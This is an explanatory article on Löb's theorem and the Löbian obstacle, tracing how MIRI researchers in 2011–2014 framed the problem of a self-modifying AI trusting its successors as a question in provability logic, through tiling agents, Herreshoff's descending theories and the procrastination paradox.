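# The Löbian obstacle and tiling agents: a worry about self-modifying AI posed as a problem in logic

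## Löb's theorem and what it means to trust a proof

The Löbian obstacle is a problem about self-modifying artificial intelligence, named after a theorem of mathematical logic. A program that rewrites itself or builds a successor needs a reason to rely on a system whose reasoning it cannot work through in advance. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, restated this worry as a question about formal proofs and found an obstacle in a theorem that the logician Martin Hugo Löb had published in 1955. Löb's theorem is about arithmetic and does not mention machines, but it already shows much of what makes the later problem hard.

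### Formal theories and statements about proofs

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, some fixed procedure must be able to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. Checking a proof is therefore mechanical and requires no insight, even if finding the proof did.

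The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms about zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication (such as that zero is not one more than any number), and the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Below, T stands for PA or any stronger theory whose axioms a machine can recognise.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA, a theory about numbers, can also express statements about proofs. He gave each symbol a number, and from these he built a number for each formula and each proof, much as a text file on a computer is in effect a long number. "x is the number of a proof in T of the formula with number y" then becomes a relation between numbers, as definite as "x is divisible by y", and arithmetic has a formula for it. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of that formula gives the provability predicate.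 For a given formula φ, □φ abbreviates the arithmetical statement that a proof of φ exists in T.

"T proves φ" is easy to confuse with □φ. The first is a statement a mathematician makes about T from outside, while the second is a sentence in T's own language, which T may or may not prove. If T proves φ, then some number encodes the proof, and T also proves □φ, because checking that number is a finite calculation. If T does not prove φ, T need not prove the negation of □φ, because that would require ruling out infinitely many candidate proofs, and no finite calculation can check them all.

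### Consistency, soundness and Gödel's second theorem

T is consistent if there is no statement such that T proves both it and its negation. An inconsistent theory is worthless because, by ordinary logic, it proves everything. T is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency, since every sound theory is consistent but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. For example, suppose we add to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is in fact consistent, the enlarged theory is also consistent (this follows from Gödel's theorem below), but it is unsound because the new axiom is false.

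The two properties also differ in how arithmetic can express them. Let ⊥ be some plainly refutable formula, such as 0 = 1. The consistency of T is then the single sentence ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of 0 = 1". Soundness does not fit into a single sentence of this kind. "Whatever T proves is true" requires a predicate for truth, and Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth shows that no formula of arithmetic can serve as one. Logicians therefore express soundness as an infinite collection of sentences, the soundness schema:

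□φ → φ, one sentence for each formula φ.

Consistency is one instance of the schema. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥ because ⊥ is refutable.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥. This rules out only a proof in T. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using a form of induction that PA lacks.

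A consistent T therefore cannot prove the whole soundness schema, because the schema includes the consistency of T. Gödel pointed this out in a short 1933 paper, as Halbach and Visser recall in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014). His remark leaves open whether ⊥ is a special case and T can prove □φ → φ for nearly every formula of ordinary mathematical interest. A theory that could establish its own reliability on questions about prime numbers, say, would be good enough for many purposes. Löb's theorem, which came out of a question unrelated to reliability, rules this out.

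### Henkin's question and Löb's answer

Gödel had shown that a consistent T does not prove a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether T proves a sentence that expresses its own provability, or can neither prove nor refute it. At first sight either answer seems possible, because the sentence is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and neither assumption leads to a contradiction.

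Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on how one writes "provable" in arithmetic, and he gave examples with opposite answers. Halbach and Visser present a simpler version that Henkin suggested. It replaces "x is provable" with "x equals t, or x is provable", where the number t encodes the sentence obtained by substituting t for x. That sentence is provable because t equals t, so the altered predicate still applies to exactly the provable formulas. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "equal to t or provable" is a different proposition from "provable", and that the question about the standard formula was still open.

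Löb solved Henkin's problem in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). He had presented the substance of the paper at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam the year before. His first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a footnote credits the anonymous referee with suggesting the general statement, now known as Löb's theorem. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he was the referee.

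**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The answer to Henkin's question follows quickly from Löb's theorem. If T proves that a sentence η is equivalent to □η, then T proves □η → η, so by the theorem T proves η.

### The proof, line by line

Kreisel's examples show that a proof cannot work for every formula that happens to pick out the provable sentences. It needs the formula to behave like provability. Löb's paper lists five conditions, and Halbach and Visser derive the theorem from three of them:

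- **Necessitation.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof of φ is a definite number, and T can verify by calculation that it encodes a proof.
- **Distribution.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ, one writes them one after the other and adds the line ψ.
- **Internal necessitation.** T proves □φ → □□φ. The argument for necessitation is itself elementary enough for T to carry out.

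These conditions exclude some predicates that look harmless. J. Barkley Rosser defined φ as provable when it has a proof and no proof with a smaller number concludes the negation of φ. If T is consistent, the formulas provable in this sense are exactly its ordinary theorems. Yet T proves the statement of "consistency" written with Rosser's predicate, which no longer expresses consistency in the sense we wanted to know about.

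The proof needs one more tool, the diagonal lemma, which goes back to Gödel. For any property of formulas that arithmetic can express, one can construct a sentence D such that T proves D equivalent to the statement that D's number has the property. The proof applies the lemma to the property "if this formula is provable, then φ".

Suppose now that T proves □φ → φ. Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T.

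1. λ ↔ (□λ → φ). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence λ with this property.
2. □(λ → (□λ → φ)). This is necessitation, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □λ → □(□λ → φ). Distribution moves the box inside.
4. □λ → (□□λ → □φ). Distribution, once more.
5. □λ → □□λ. This is internal necessitation.
6. □λ → □φ. Lines 4 and 5 give this by plain logic: □λ yields □□λ, and the two together yield □φ.
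7. □λ → φ. Here the supposition □φ → φ enters, for the only time.
8. λ. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1, so its left-hand side follows.
9. □λ. This is necessitation, applied to line 8.
10. φ. Lines 7 and 9 give it directly.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ. They use only the diagonal lemma and the three conditions to show that if λ is provable, so is φ. The supposition then lets us infer φ from "φ is provable", and this one extra step is enough for the remaining lines to prove φ.

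Löb added an informal counterpart at the end of his paper. Let A be any statement, true or false, and let B be the self-referential statement "If B is true, A is true as well". If B is true, then A is true, because of what B states. This conditional is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The argument can "prove" anything. It is a paradox in ordinary language because everyone accepts the step from "B is true" to B. Formal provability does not automatically allow the corresponding step from □φ to φ, so lines 1 to 6 get only as far as □φ. Assuming □φ → φ supplies the missing step for φ, and the paradoxical reasoning then becomes an ordinary proof.

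Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent T does not prove its own consistency, follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. Suppose T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥. This sentence is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥ and is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from applying Gödel's second theorem to each sentence that T does not prove. Suppose T does not prove φ. Then T with the added axiom ¬φ is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove its own consistency. But its consistency amounts to the statement that T does not prove φ, that is, ¬□φ. So T with ¬φ added does not prove ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ or, equivalently, its contrapositive □φ → φ.

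### Accepting each proof without vouching for all of them

Löb's theorem implies that T proves an instance of the soundness schema, "if T proves φ, then φ", exactly when T already proves φ. The instances T proves therefore add no information, since φ by itself implies every conditional of the form "if anything at all, then φ".

For example, Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. A mathematician who trusts PA will agree that if PA proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional statement only if it proves the conjecture itself. So nobody can use PA to show that a PA proof of the conjecture would be reliable before the conjecture is settled.

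If φ has a proof in T, then φ is a theorem of T and can be used like any other. Löb's theorem restricts only the general claim that if a proof of φ exists in T, then φ holds. Consistency shows the same pattern. If T is consistent, then for each number n, T proves that n does not encode a proof of ⊥, because one can check n directly. But T does not prove the general statement that no n encodes such a proof. This distinction between trusting a particular proof and trusting proofs in general recurs in nearly every attempt to get round Löb's theorem.

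The gap is also not evidence that T is unsound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, all of PA's theorems are true of the natural numbers, but PA cannot prove this. T even proves a version of Löb's theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

### The hierarchy T, T+1, T+2

A person who believes that T is sound can remedy this by adding the soundness schema for T as new axioms, which gives a theory called T+1. If the axioms of T are true, so are its theorems. Every added sentence □φ → φ is then true, so T+1 is also sound. If T is consistent, T+1 is strictly stronger than T, since it proves ¬□⊥.

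The box in these axioms still refers to proofs in T. Provability in T+1 is a different predicate, because T+1 has more axioms and hence more proofs. T+1 proves every instance of the soundness schema for T, but it cannot do the same for itself, because Löb's theorem applies to T+1 just as it did to T. Proving the instances for T+1 requires T+2, which adds them as axioms, and so on. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to define a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema. But that theory would prove □φ → φ for every φ, with the box referring to its own proofs, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

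The schema comes in two strengths, which differ in how much each step gains. The local version contains □φ → φ for each complete sentence φ. The uniform version also covers formulas with a variable, and says that for every number x, if T proves φ of x, then φ holds of x. Adding the uniform version to PA makes Goodstein's theorem provable, while adding the local version does not. The theorem concerns a family of number sequences, one for each starting number, and states that they all eventually reach zero. For any particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches zero, since the finished calculation is a proof. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the statement for all starting numbers. PA does prove, however, that it has a proof for each starting number, and the uniform schema turns this into Goodstein's theorem.

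The construction continues past the finite steps. Ordinals are numbers for positions in a sequence that can continue past infinity: after 0, 1, 2 and the other finite positions comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on. T+ω is the theory that has all the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and the rest. Any proof in T+ω uses finitely many axioms, so it already belongs to some T+n with n finite. T+ω still cannot prove its own soundness schema, and adding that schema gives T+(ω+1). The process can continue as long as there is a mechanical way to describe the ordinal, so that a machine can still recognise the axioms. If the axioms of T are true, then every theory reached this way is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, though proving this requires a strong enough theory outside the sequence.

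Alan Turing studied such progressions in the 1930s, and Solomon Feferman did so again around 1960, long before AI researchers used them. In a 1962 paper, Feferman showed that adding uniform schemas repeatedly, along suitable paths through the ordinals, proves every true statement of arithmetic. *In Memoriam Solomon Feferman 1928–2016* calls this result remarkable. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) gives ω^(ω^(ω+1)) as an upper bound on how far his construction has to go.

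Suppose T describes the beliefs of a reasoner who believes exactly what T proves, and read □φ as "I can prove φ". In the usual logics of knowledge, "if I know it, it is true" is a basic principle. This reasoner accepts the conclusion of any proof it completes, but it can believe "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it already believes φ. This becomes a practical problem when a second reasoner, with the same axioms and rules, reports that it has proved φ but does not show the proof. Even if the first reasoner believes the report, it has no general way to conclude φ without finding a proof itself.

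## How the worry about self-modifying AI became a problem in logic, 2011 to 2013

A machine that builds its own successor has to decide in advance whether to let it act on conclusions that the builder has not checked. The builder is in the same position as the reasoner who hears that someone else has found a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had been concerned with this situation for years. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes his aim as a decision theory for agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their own source code.

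Preserving an AI's goal through self-improvement is difficult because the AI may rewrite itself many times, and the goal has to survive every rewrite. If each rewrite independently has a 99 percent chance of leaving the goal intact, the goal has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand. Mathematical proof looks attractive here because valid reasoning from true premises leads to true conclusions, however many steps it takes.

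The other difficulty is that nobody can predict in detail what a more capable system will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and concluded from this that it would try to win. The entry uses "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for this kind of reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs are unpredictable. A self-improving AI would have to reason about its next version in the same way.

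### From a mailing list to a conference talk

The question had already come up around 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, in a thread prompted by the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. In that thread, Wei Dai suggested a way to avoid the soundness schema. An agent that wants to replace its theorem prover could prove that the new prover has exactly the same theorems as the old one, without having to prove that those theorems are true.

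Yudkowsky returned to the problem in a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He asked how, given Löb's theorem, an AI could replace itself with a better version that believes in as much mathematics as the original. *AI reflection problem*, a summary of the talk on the forum LessWrong, describes the obvious first attempt, which is to give the AI the soundness schema for its own theory, but Löb's theorem rules this out.

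Readers discussing the summary brought up Wei Dai's old answer, and one of them explained where it falls short. The agent can copy its prover if it is willing to act on conclusions of the form "this is good, provided that I am consistent". But it then needs to approve a successor that also acts on such conclusions, and it cannot prove that an action that is good assuming consistency is good without that assumption. It therefore cannot replicate the decision rule that allowed it to copy the prover.

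Another reader connected the problem with the difference between trusting a particular proof and trusting proofs in general. The original AI could check any proof the modified AI produced and accept it. But to have a reason for the modification, it must know beforehand that it could accept every proof the new version could produce.

### Fallenstein's game

In August 2012 Benja Fallenstein turned Yudkowsky's challenge into a small game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (Fallenstein 2012). An opponent named Professor Quirrell, after the Harry Potter character, shows the player a computer program. The player can take the winnings and stop, double the score and continue, or self-destruct, which forfeits everything. A player who doubles gives up control to that program, which makes the choice in the next round, when Quirrell presents a new program. Quirrell will bring about self-destruction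 if he can, so a program is safe only if it never self-destructs and hands control only to programs that are also safe.

The game keeps the worry that a rewrite might destroy what the agent values, but leaves out the comparison of better and worse rewrites. Fallenstein then defined a series of players, AI(n), each of which searches a fixed, enormous number of theorems of PA+n, Peano arithmetic with n layers of soundness axioms added. AI(n) doubles if one of those theorems is that the offered program is safe, and otherwise takes the winnings.

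Suppose AI(7) is in control and Quirrell offers AI(6). AI(6) accepts only what PA+6 proves safe, and PA+7 has an axiom that whatever PA+6 proves is true. PA+7 therefore proves AI(6) safe, and AI(7) doubles the score. If Quirrell offers AI(7) a copy of itself, the argument fails because PA+7 has no such axiom about its own proofs. Even if a friendly Quirrell offers AI(6), AI(5) and so on down to AI(0), the score can double only seven more times, to 128 times what it was, because AI(0) has "run out of math to believe in", as Fallenstein put it.

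Fallenstein also proposed a solution in which every program uses the same theory, with an unspecified number in it. The game's exact rules mattered more for formulating the problem, because they let anyone tell whether a proposed solution worked. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai and others asked whether reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics might remove the difficulty altogether. One participant answered that proofs at least gave a grasp of how to think about safe rewriting, while nobody yet had a clear picture of the alternative.

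### Workshops and a first draft

Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff had by then tried several approaches. In November 2012 they spent a week on the problem with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano, at MIRI's first workshop on logic, probability and reflection. The workshop led to a proposal by Christiano to use probabilities, which Yudkowsky presented in March 2013 in the post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. The post also had to explain the problem, because the main description online was still Yudkowsky's short Summit talk. He wrote that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems, so an AI seems unable to build a successor that trusts as much mathematics as it does.

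The second workshop ran from 3 to 24 April 2013. According to MIRI's announcement (2013), the four earlier participants attended the first part with eight others, including Fallenstein and the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey.

In June 2013 Yudkowsky released a draft of about 20,000 words, written with Herreshoff for readers with a strong mathematical background. In his announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), he credits the original research to Herreshoff and himself and says that both workshops refined it. In July MIRI devoted a third workshop to the Löbian obstacle, bringing more people to the problem (MIRI, 2013). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft of October 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, sets out the model in full.

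The word "tiling" comes from identical tiles covering a plane. An agent tiles if it approves a successor with the same design and decision rule, which approves another such successor, and so on without end. Self-modification is a special case of building an agent, in which the machine builds a slightly different version of itself on its own hardware and hands over control. Most changes to a program leave most of it unchanged, so a theory of self-improvement should at least handle a successor that is nearly a copy.

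### The parent, the successor and the rule for acting

The model has a parent agent, A1, and a possible successor, A0. A1 has a goal, G, which an outcome either meets or fails to meet. A1 may also accept a default outcome, N, in which nothing important happens. N does not achieve the goal, but it does no harm. A1 must avoid all outcomes except N and those that meet G. The model contains no probabilities.

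Each agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action leads to G, or at worst to N. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing. The allowance for N matters when A1 considers building A0, because A0 might never find a proof. A1 cannot guarantee that A0 will achieve anything, but it may be able to prove that A0 will do no damage.

A small example uses two registers, which are places in a computer's memory that each hold a number. The goal is for the numbers to add up to 8 and multiply to 12, so they must be 2 and 6, in either order. For the model, it is enough to rank three kinds of outcome: correct numbers are best, untouched registers are acceptable, and wrong numbers are worst.

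A1 considers building A0 to fill the registers instead of filling them itself. A0 will write a pair of numbers only after it has found a proof, in its own theory, that they have the required sum and product. A1 can learn this much by reading A0's program, which writes nothing to the registers until a proof checker has accepted a proof. A1 does not need to know which proof A0 will find.

### The line that needs soundness

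A1 can build A0 only if it proves that doing so leads to G or N. Let b stand for the statement that A0 takes a certain action, and let □₀ mean "A0's theory has a proof that". Assuming A1 builds A0, the argument would run as follows.

1. For every action b: b → □₀(b → (G or N)). A0 acts only on a proof, which A1 knows from A0's design.
2. If A0 takes no action, then N. This is a fact about the environment.
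3. For every action b: □₀(b → (G or N)) → (b → (G or N)). If A0's theory proves that the action leads to G or N, then it does.
4. For every action b: b → (G or N). This follows from lines 1 and 3.
5. G or N. Line 4 covers the case in which A0 acts and line 2 the case in which it does not.

The only problematic step is line 3. Line 1 establishes only that a proof exists, but A1 needs the proof's conclusion. To infer the conclusion from the proof's existence, A1 needs the soundness schema for A0's theory, applied to statements about A0's actions. It needs the uniform version of the schema because a single line covers every action.

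The argument works if A0 uses a weaker theory whose soundness A1 can prove. But if both agents use the same theory T, then by Löb's theorem, T proves an instance of line 3 only if it already proves the statement that A0's proof was supposed to establish. A1 would have to determine for itself whether each of A0's possible actions is safe, before A0 has done any work.

A single wrong answer for the registers, 3 and 5, shows the difficulty. These numbers have the right sum, but their product is 15, not 12. To prove that building A0 does no damage, A1 must rule out that A0 ever writes them. A0 would write them only if it found a proof in T that 3 times 5 is 12. T refutes this equation by a short calculation, so it can also prove the equation only if T is inconsistent. To rule out the mistake however long A0 searches, A1 would therefore have to prove in T that T is consistent. By Gödel's second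 incompleteness theorem, this is impossible if T is consistent.

A programmer who believes that T is sound can see that A0 will never write 3 and 5. A1 would itself act at once on any proof in T that it found, yet it cannot approve another machine on the grounds that it does the same. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. The argument does not assume that A0 is faulty or that its goal differs from A1's.

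### Three generations and no more

The hierarchy T, T+1, T+2 is a partial remedy. If A1 uses T+1 and A0 uses T, then A1 has the soundness schema for T among its axioms and can prove line 3. But A0 still cannot approve a successor that also uses T.

If the first agent instead uses T+3, it can approve a successor that uses T+2, which can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. This last agent can still act on proofs in T, so it could fill the registers with 2 and 6, but it cannot pass the task on to another agent like itself.

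A larger starting number only delays the end of the chain. Starting from T+1,000,000 allows a million generations. An agent that uses T+ω, the theory that combines all the finite levels, can trust a successor that uses T+n for any finite n, but once it builds one with a particular n, only finitely many generations can follow. Higher ordinals do not help, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

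The agents also lose mathematical knowledge from one version to the next. If a parent uses PA+1, with uniform soundness axioms, and its successor uses PA, the parent can prove Goodstein's theorem but the successor can't. In this model, an AI can justify a new version of itself only by giving it a weaker theory, even if the new version has faster hardware and a better method of searching for proofs. This conflicts with the expectation that a self-improving AI would become more capable with each version.

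### Predicting a smarter agent and the role of quantifiers

In the register example, A1 could instead simply work out that A0 will write 2 and 6, check that these numbers are correct, and build A0 without any view about the soundness of T. This works whenever the parent can calculate everything the successor will do. But there is little point in building a more capable agent if the parent must first work out everything that agent will do.

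At the April 2013 workshop, Yudkowsky turned this thought into a condition on proofs, which he named the Vingean principle. In the discussion of Fallenstein's post, he explained that the successor's actions and sensor readings should appear only inside quantifiers such as "for every action". A1 may base its approval on a proof that every pair of numbers A0 writes will have passed the proof checker, but not on a proof that A0 will write 2 in one register and 6 in the other.

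He reasoned that a parent checking possibilities one at a time must consider every combination of what the successor might sense, what it might do and the state of the world. Suppose the parent, A1, can examine about a billion cases, or roughly 2 to the power of 30. Thirty yes-or-no features, divided among sensors, actions and the world, would use up its capacity, and each further feature would double the work. A parent restricted to this method can approve only successors far smaller than itself.

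Lines 1 to 5 of the argument above satisfy the condition, since b occurs in them only under "for every action". Deep Blue's programmers had this sort of knowledge: they knew how it chose among moves but not which move it would choose. The condition also turned a loose remark about intelligence into something that one can check by reading a proof. It does not define what makes one agent more intelligent than another, but the obstacle arises in the model without such a definition.

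### Why it takes three principles

The Löbian obstacle arises when Yudkowsky and Herreshoff combine the Vingean principle with two others. The tiling principle is that an agent should be able to approve successors of essentially its own design, and the naturalistic principle is that it should judge building or changing an agent by the same rule as any other action. The obstacle can be avoided by giving up any one of the three.

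Without the Vingean principle, A1 checks A0's particular actions and never needs line 3. Without the tiling principle, a parent with T+1 can build a successor with T and stop there. The naturalistic principle is the least obvious of the three, and a divided decision rule shows what it contributes. Suppose an agent may act in either of two cases:

- The action does not create or modify an agent, and the agent has proved that it leads to G or N.
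- The action creates or modifies an agent, and the agent has proved that the new agent uses the same theory T and follows this same divided rule.

Now A1 can build A0 without line 3. It inspects A0's program, confirms that A0 uses the same theory and rule, and builds it. A0 can build its own successor in the same way, and the series never has to end. If T is sound, none of these agents will do harm. A1 cannot prove this in T, but the rule no longer requires it to.

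Programs of this kind exist for Fallenstein's game. They recognise copies of themselves by quining, which lets a program refer to its own complete source code. Wei Dai constructed one that also accepts provably equivalent versions of itself, such as one optimised for speed. Yudkowsky later objected that such solutions work when the parent knows the successor's exact strategy beforehand, which would violate the Vingean principle. Another participant replied with a version of the game in which the programs arrive encrypted and the time allowed for decryption grows each round. Nearly all the successors are then unpredictable to the first program, yet quining still succeeds. This is a good reply, so the case against quining has to rest on the naturalistic principle.

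Yudkowsky's first reply to Wei Dai had already rested on it. All the quining approaches that he and Herreshoff had considered treated "modify self" differently from "do something in the environment". Suppose an AI uses a robot arm to assemble a copy of itself out of transistors. If its special rule covers only changes to its own code, it must judge the copy by the ordinary rule, and the obstacle returns. The divided rule above extends the special rule to everything that counts as an agent, but the AI must then separate agents from other physical processes and apply a different standard of proof to each. It also no longer chooses all its actions by what it can prove about their consequences. A reader of the 2011 summary had noticed the same asymmetry in the Gödel machine, which might accept a program through its self-improvement module but refuse the same program if it came about in any other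 way.

A more realistic view of an AI's place in the world therefore makes the logical problem harder. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) connects the problem directly with agents that see their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. Someone who would accept a special rule for self-modification in a real system can regard the obstacle as a result of demanding too much uniformity. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the uniformity because a machine can affect its future selves in many ways, and a designer can hardly list them all in advance.

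### What a solution should provide, and what the model does not claim

The 2013 draft has four desiderata for a better account of trust between agents:

- Indefinitely tiling trust. Each generation can approve the next without using up a limited supply of confidence. The hierarchy of theories fails here because every step down brings the end closer.
- Coherent quantified belief. An agent's general beliefs should fit its beliefs about particular cases. It would be strange for an agent to accept, for each number it considers, that the number has some property, and also to believe that some number lacks it. Such a combination can be logically consistent, which is why consistency alone is too weak a standard.
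- Reflective trust. An agent should be able to rely on its own reasoning, including conclusions it has yet to reach. Löb's theorem excludes the strongest form of this, the full soundness schema for the agent's own theory, so a solution has to find a weaker form that is still of use.
- Naturalistic trust. The agent should come to trust another reasoner by understanding how it works as part of the world, without a separate rule for agents. The divided rule fails on this point even though it tiles for ever.

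Together these require more than a successful series of copies. A construction could let every agent approve the next and still leave each with beliefs that no sensible reasoner would hold, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated their own technical workarounds for the obstacle as partial answers.

They did not propose building a machine that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory, and the formalism is not a design for an AI. They also did not predict that Gödel's theorems would prevent people from building self-improving machines. The obstacle applies to agents that demand a proof before every action. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing that agents who reason with probabilities do not face it in this form.

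## The first constructions that let an agent trust its successors, 2012 to 2014

The hierarchy T+3, T+2, T+1, T runs out because it has a lowest member. An obvious remedy is an infinite list of theories with no lowest member, each of which proves the next one sound.

### An endless list of theories

The theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on form an infinite sequence in which each Tₙ consists of PA together with the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Each definition refers to the next, but the diagonal lemma makes the whole sequence definable, and a machine can recognise the axioms of any Tₙ. An agent using T₀ could approve a successor using T₁, which could approve one using T₂, and so on without end.

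No theory in the list is stronger than the one before it. If Tₙ₊₁ proves a statement, then Tₙ proves that this proof exists, and Tₙ can then derive the statement from its axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. Every theorem of a later theory is therefore also a theorem of T₀.

Every theory in this list is inconsistent. T₀ is related to T₁ exactly as T₁ is to T₂, so the theories differ only in their numbers. Adding one to the number of every theory mentioned in a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀ should therefore turn it into a proof of 0 = 1 in T₁. If T₀ proves that this translation always works, it also proves its own consistency, because its axioms rule out a contradiction in T₁. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T₀ is then inconsistent.

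Renumbering is not quite a proof, because a derivation in T₆ might use the fact that 7 is prime, which fails when 7 becomes 8. An exact version avoids naming any particular theory. It adds to PA an axiom C, which states that at least one theory in the list is consistent.

1. Suppose that C holds, and let Tₖ be a consistent theory in the list.
2. Tₖ proves that Tₖ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₖ proves C.
3. Any proof in PA with C therefore translates into a proof in Tₖ. Wherever the original uses C as an axiom, the translation inserts Tₖ's proof of C.
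4. Tₖ is consistent, so no proof in PA with C ends in a contradiction.

These steps can be formalized in PA with C, so PA with C proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes C. But T₀ includes PA and proves C, so T₀ is inconsistent, and the same reasoning applies to every other theory in the list.

### Herreshoff's repair

The argument depends on step 2, where PA has to establish something about Tₖ without knowing which number k is. Marcello Herreshoff found axioms for which PA can confirm step 2 for each particular number, but not for all numbers at once. They mention ZF, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics and a much stronger theory than PA. In the repaired list, Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

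(n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ),

where □ₙ₊₁ means "Tₙ₊₁ has a proof that". As before, the full version also covers formulas with a variable.

If ZF is consistent, as most mathematicians assume, then the number 7 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, and PA can prove this by calculation. T₇ can therefore prove the whole soundness schema for T₈ without the condition. The same is true for every other number, so each agent can approve a successor that uses the next theory, just as in the failed list.

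The contradiction no longer follows. To carry out step 2 for an unknown k, PA would have to prove that no number encodes a contradiction in ZF, which is to say that ZF is consistent. PA cannot prove this. If it did, ZF would prove its own consistency, because ZF proves everything about numbers that PA proves.

The new theories still need a consistency proof. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives one for a close variant of Herreshoff's list, and the same method applies here. The proof begins by supposing, inside ZF, that ZF is inconsistent.

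1. Some smallest number n then encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF.
2. The special axioms of Tₙ begin with a false condition, so they have no effect, and Tₙ proves only what PA proves.
3. Tₙ₋₁ is then PA with the soundness schema for PA, which is PA+1. Tₙ₋₂ is PA+2, and T₀ is PA+n.
4. ZF proves that all these finite levels are sound, so T₀ is consistent.

ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. Now suppose, reasoning outside ZF, that T₀ is inconsistent. Some finite proof shows this, and ZF can verify that proof, so ZF proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories prove nothing that T₀ does not prove, so they are also consistent.

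The drawback is that each of these theories proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent using T₀ can prove of any particular number that it does not encode a contradiction in ZF, but the agent also believes that some number does. Fallenstein points out that the theories are consistent but unsound.

The false belief can affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent's goal is for a program to stop eventually, and the program tests one number after another until it finds a contradiction in ZF. An agent using T₀ can prove that starting the program achieves this goal, but if ZF is consistent, the program never stops. However long the agent watches, it sees only that the program has not stopped yet, which does not refute its belief that the program will stop later.

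### The procrastination paradox

This kind of mistake does not depend on set theory. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate it with an agent whose goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. The agent can press the button now or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with its program unchanged.

The agent considers doing nothing. At the next step, it will either press the button or have found an argument that someone will press it later. If the agent trusts its future reasoning, it can conclude that someone will press the button in either case, so it is fine to wait. At the next step it reasons the same way and waits again, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

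The formal model divides an agent into two parts. A "suggester" searches for good actions, but the agent doesn't fully trust it. A verifier accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a fallback action. Without a valid proof, the agent takes the fallback. If the fallback is to do nothing, the agent should at least avoid making things worse.

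In the button example, the fallback is to press, which has utility 1. The utility of waiting is whatever the agent achieves at the next step. If the agent's theory includes its own soundness schema, the suggester can prove that the agent at the next step will do at least as well as its fallback, because it will take a different action only with a proof that the action is at least as good. Waiting therefore has utility of at least 1, and the verifier accepts it.

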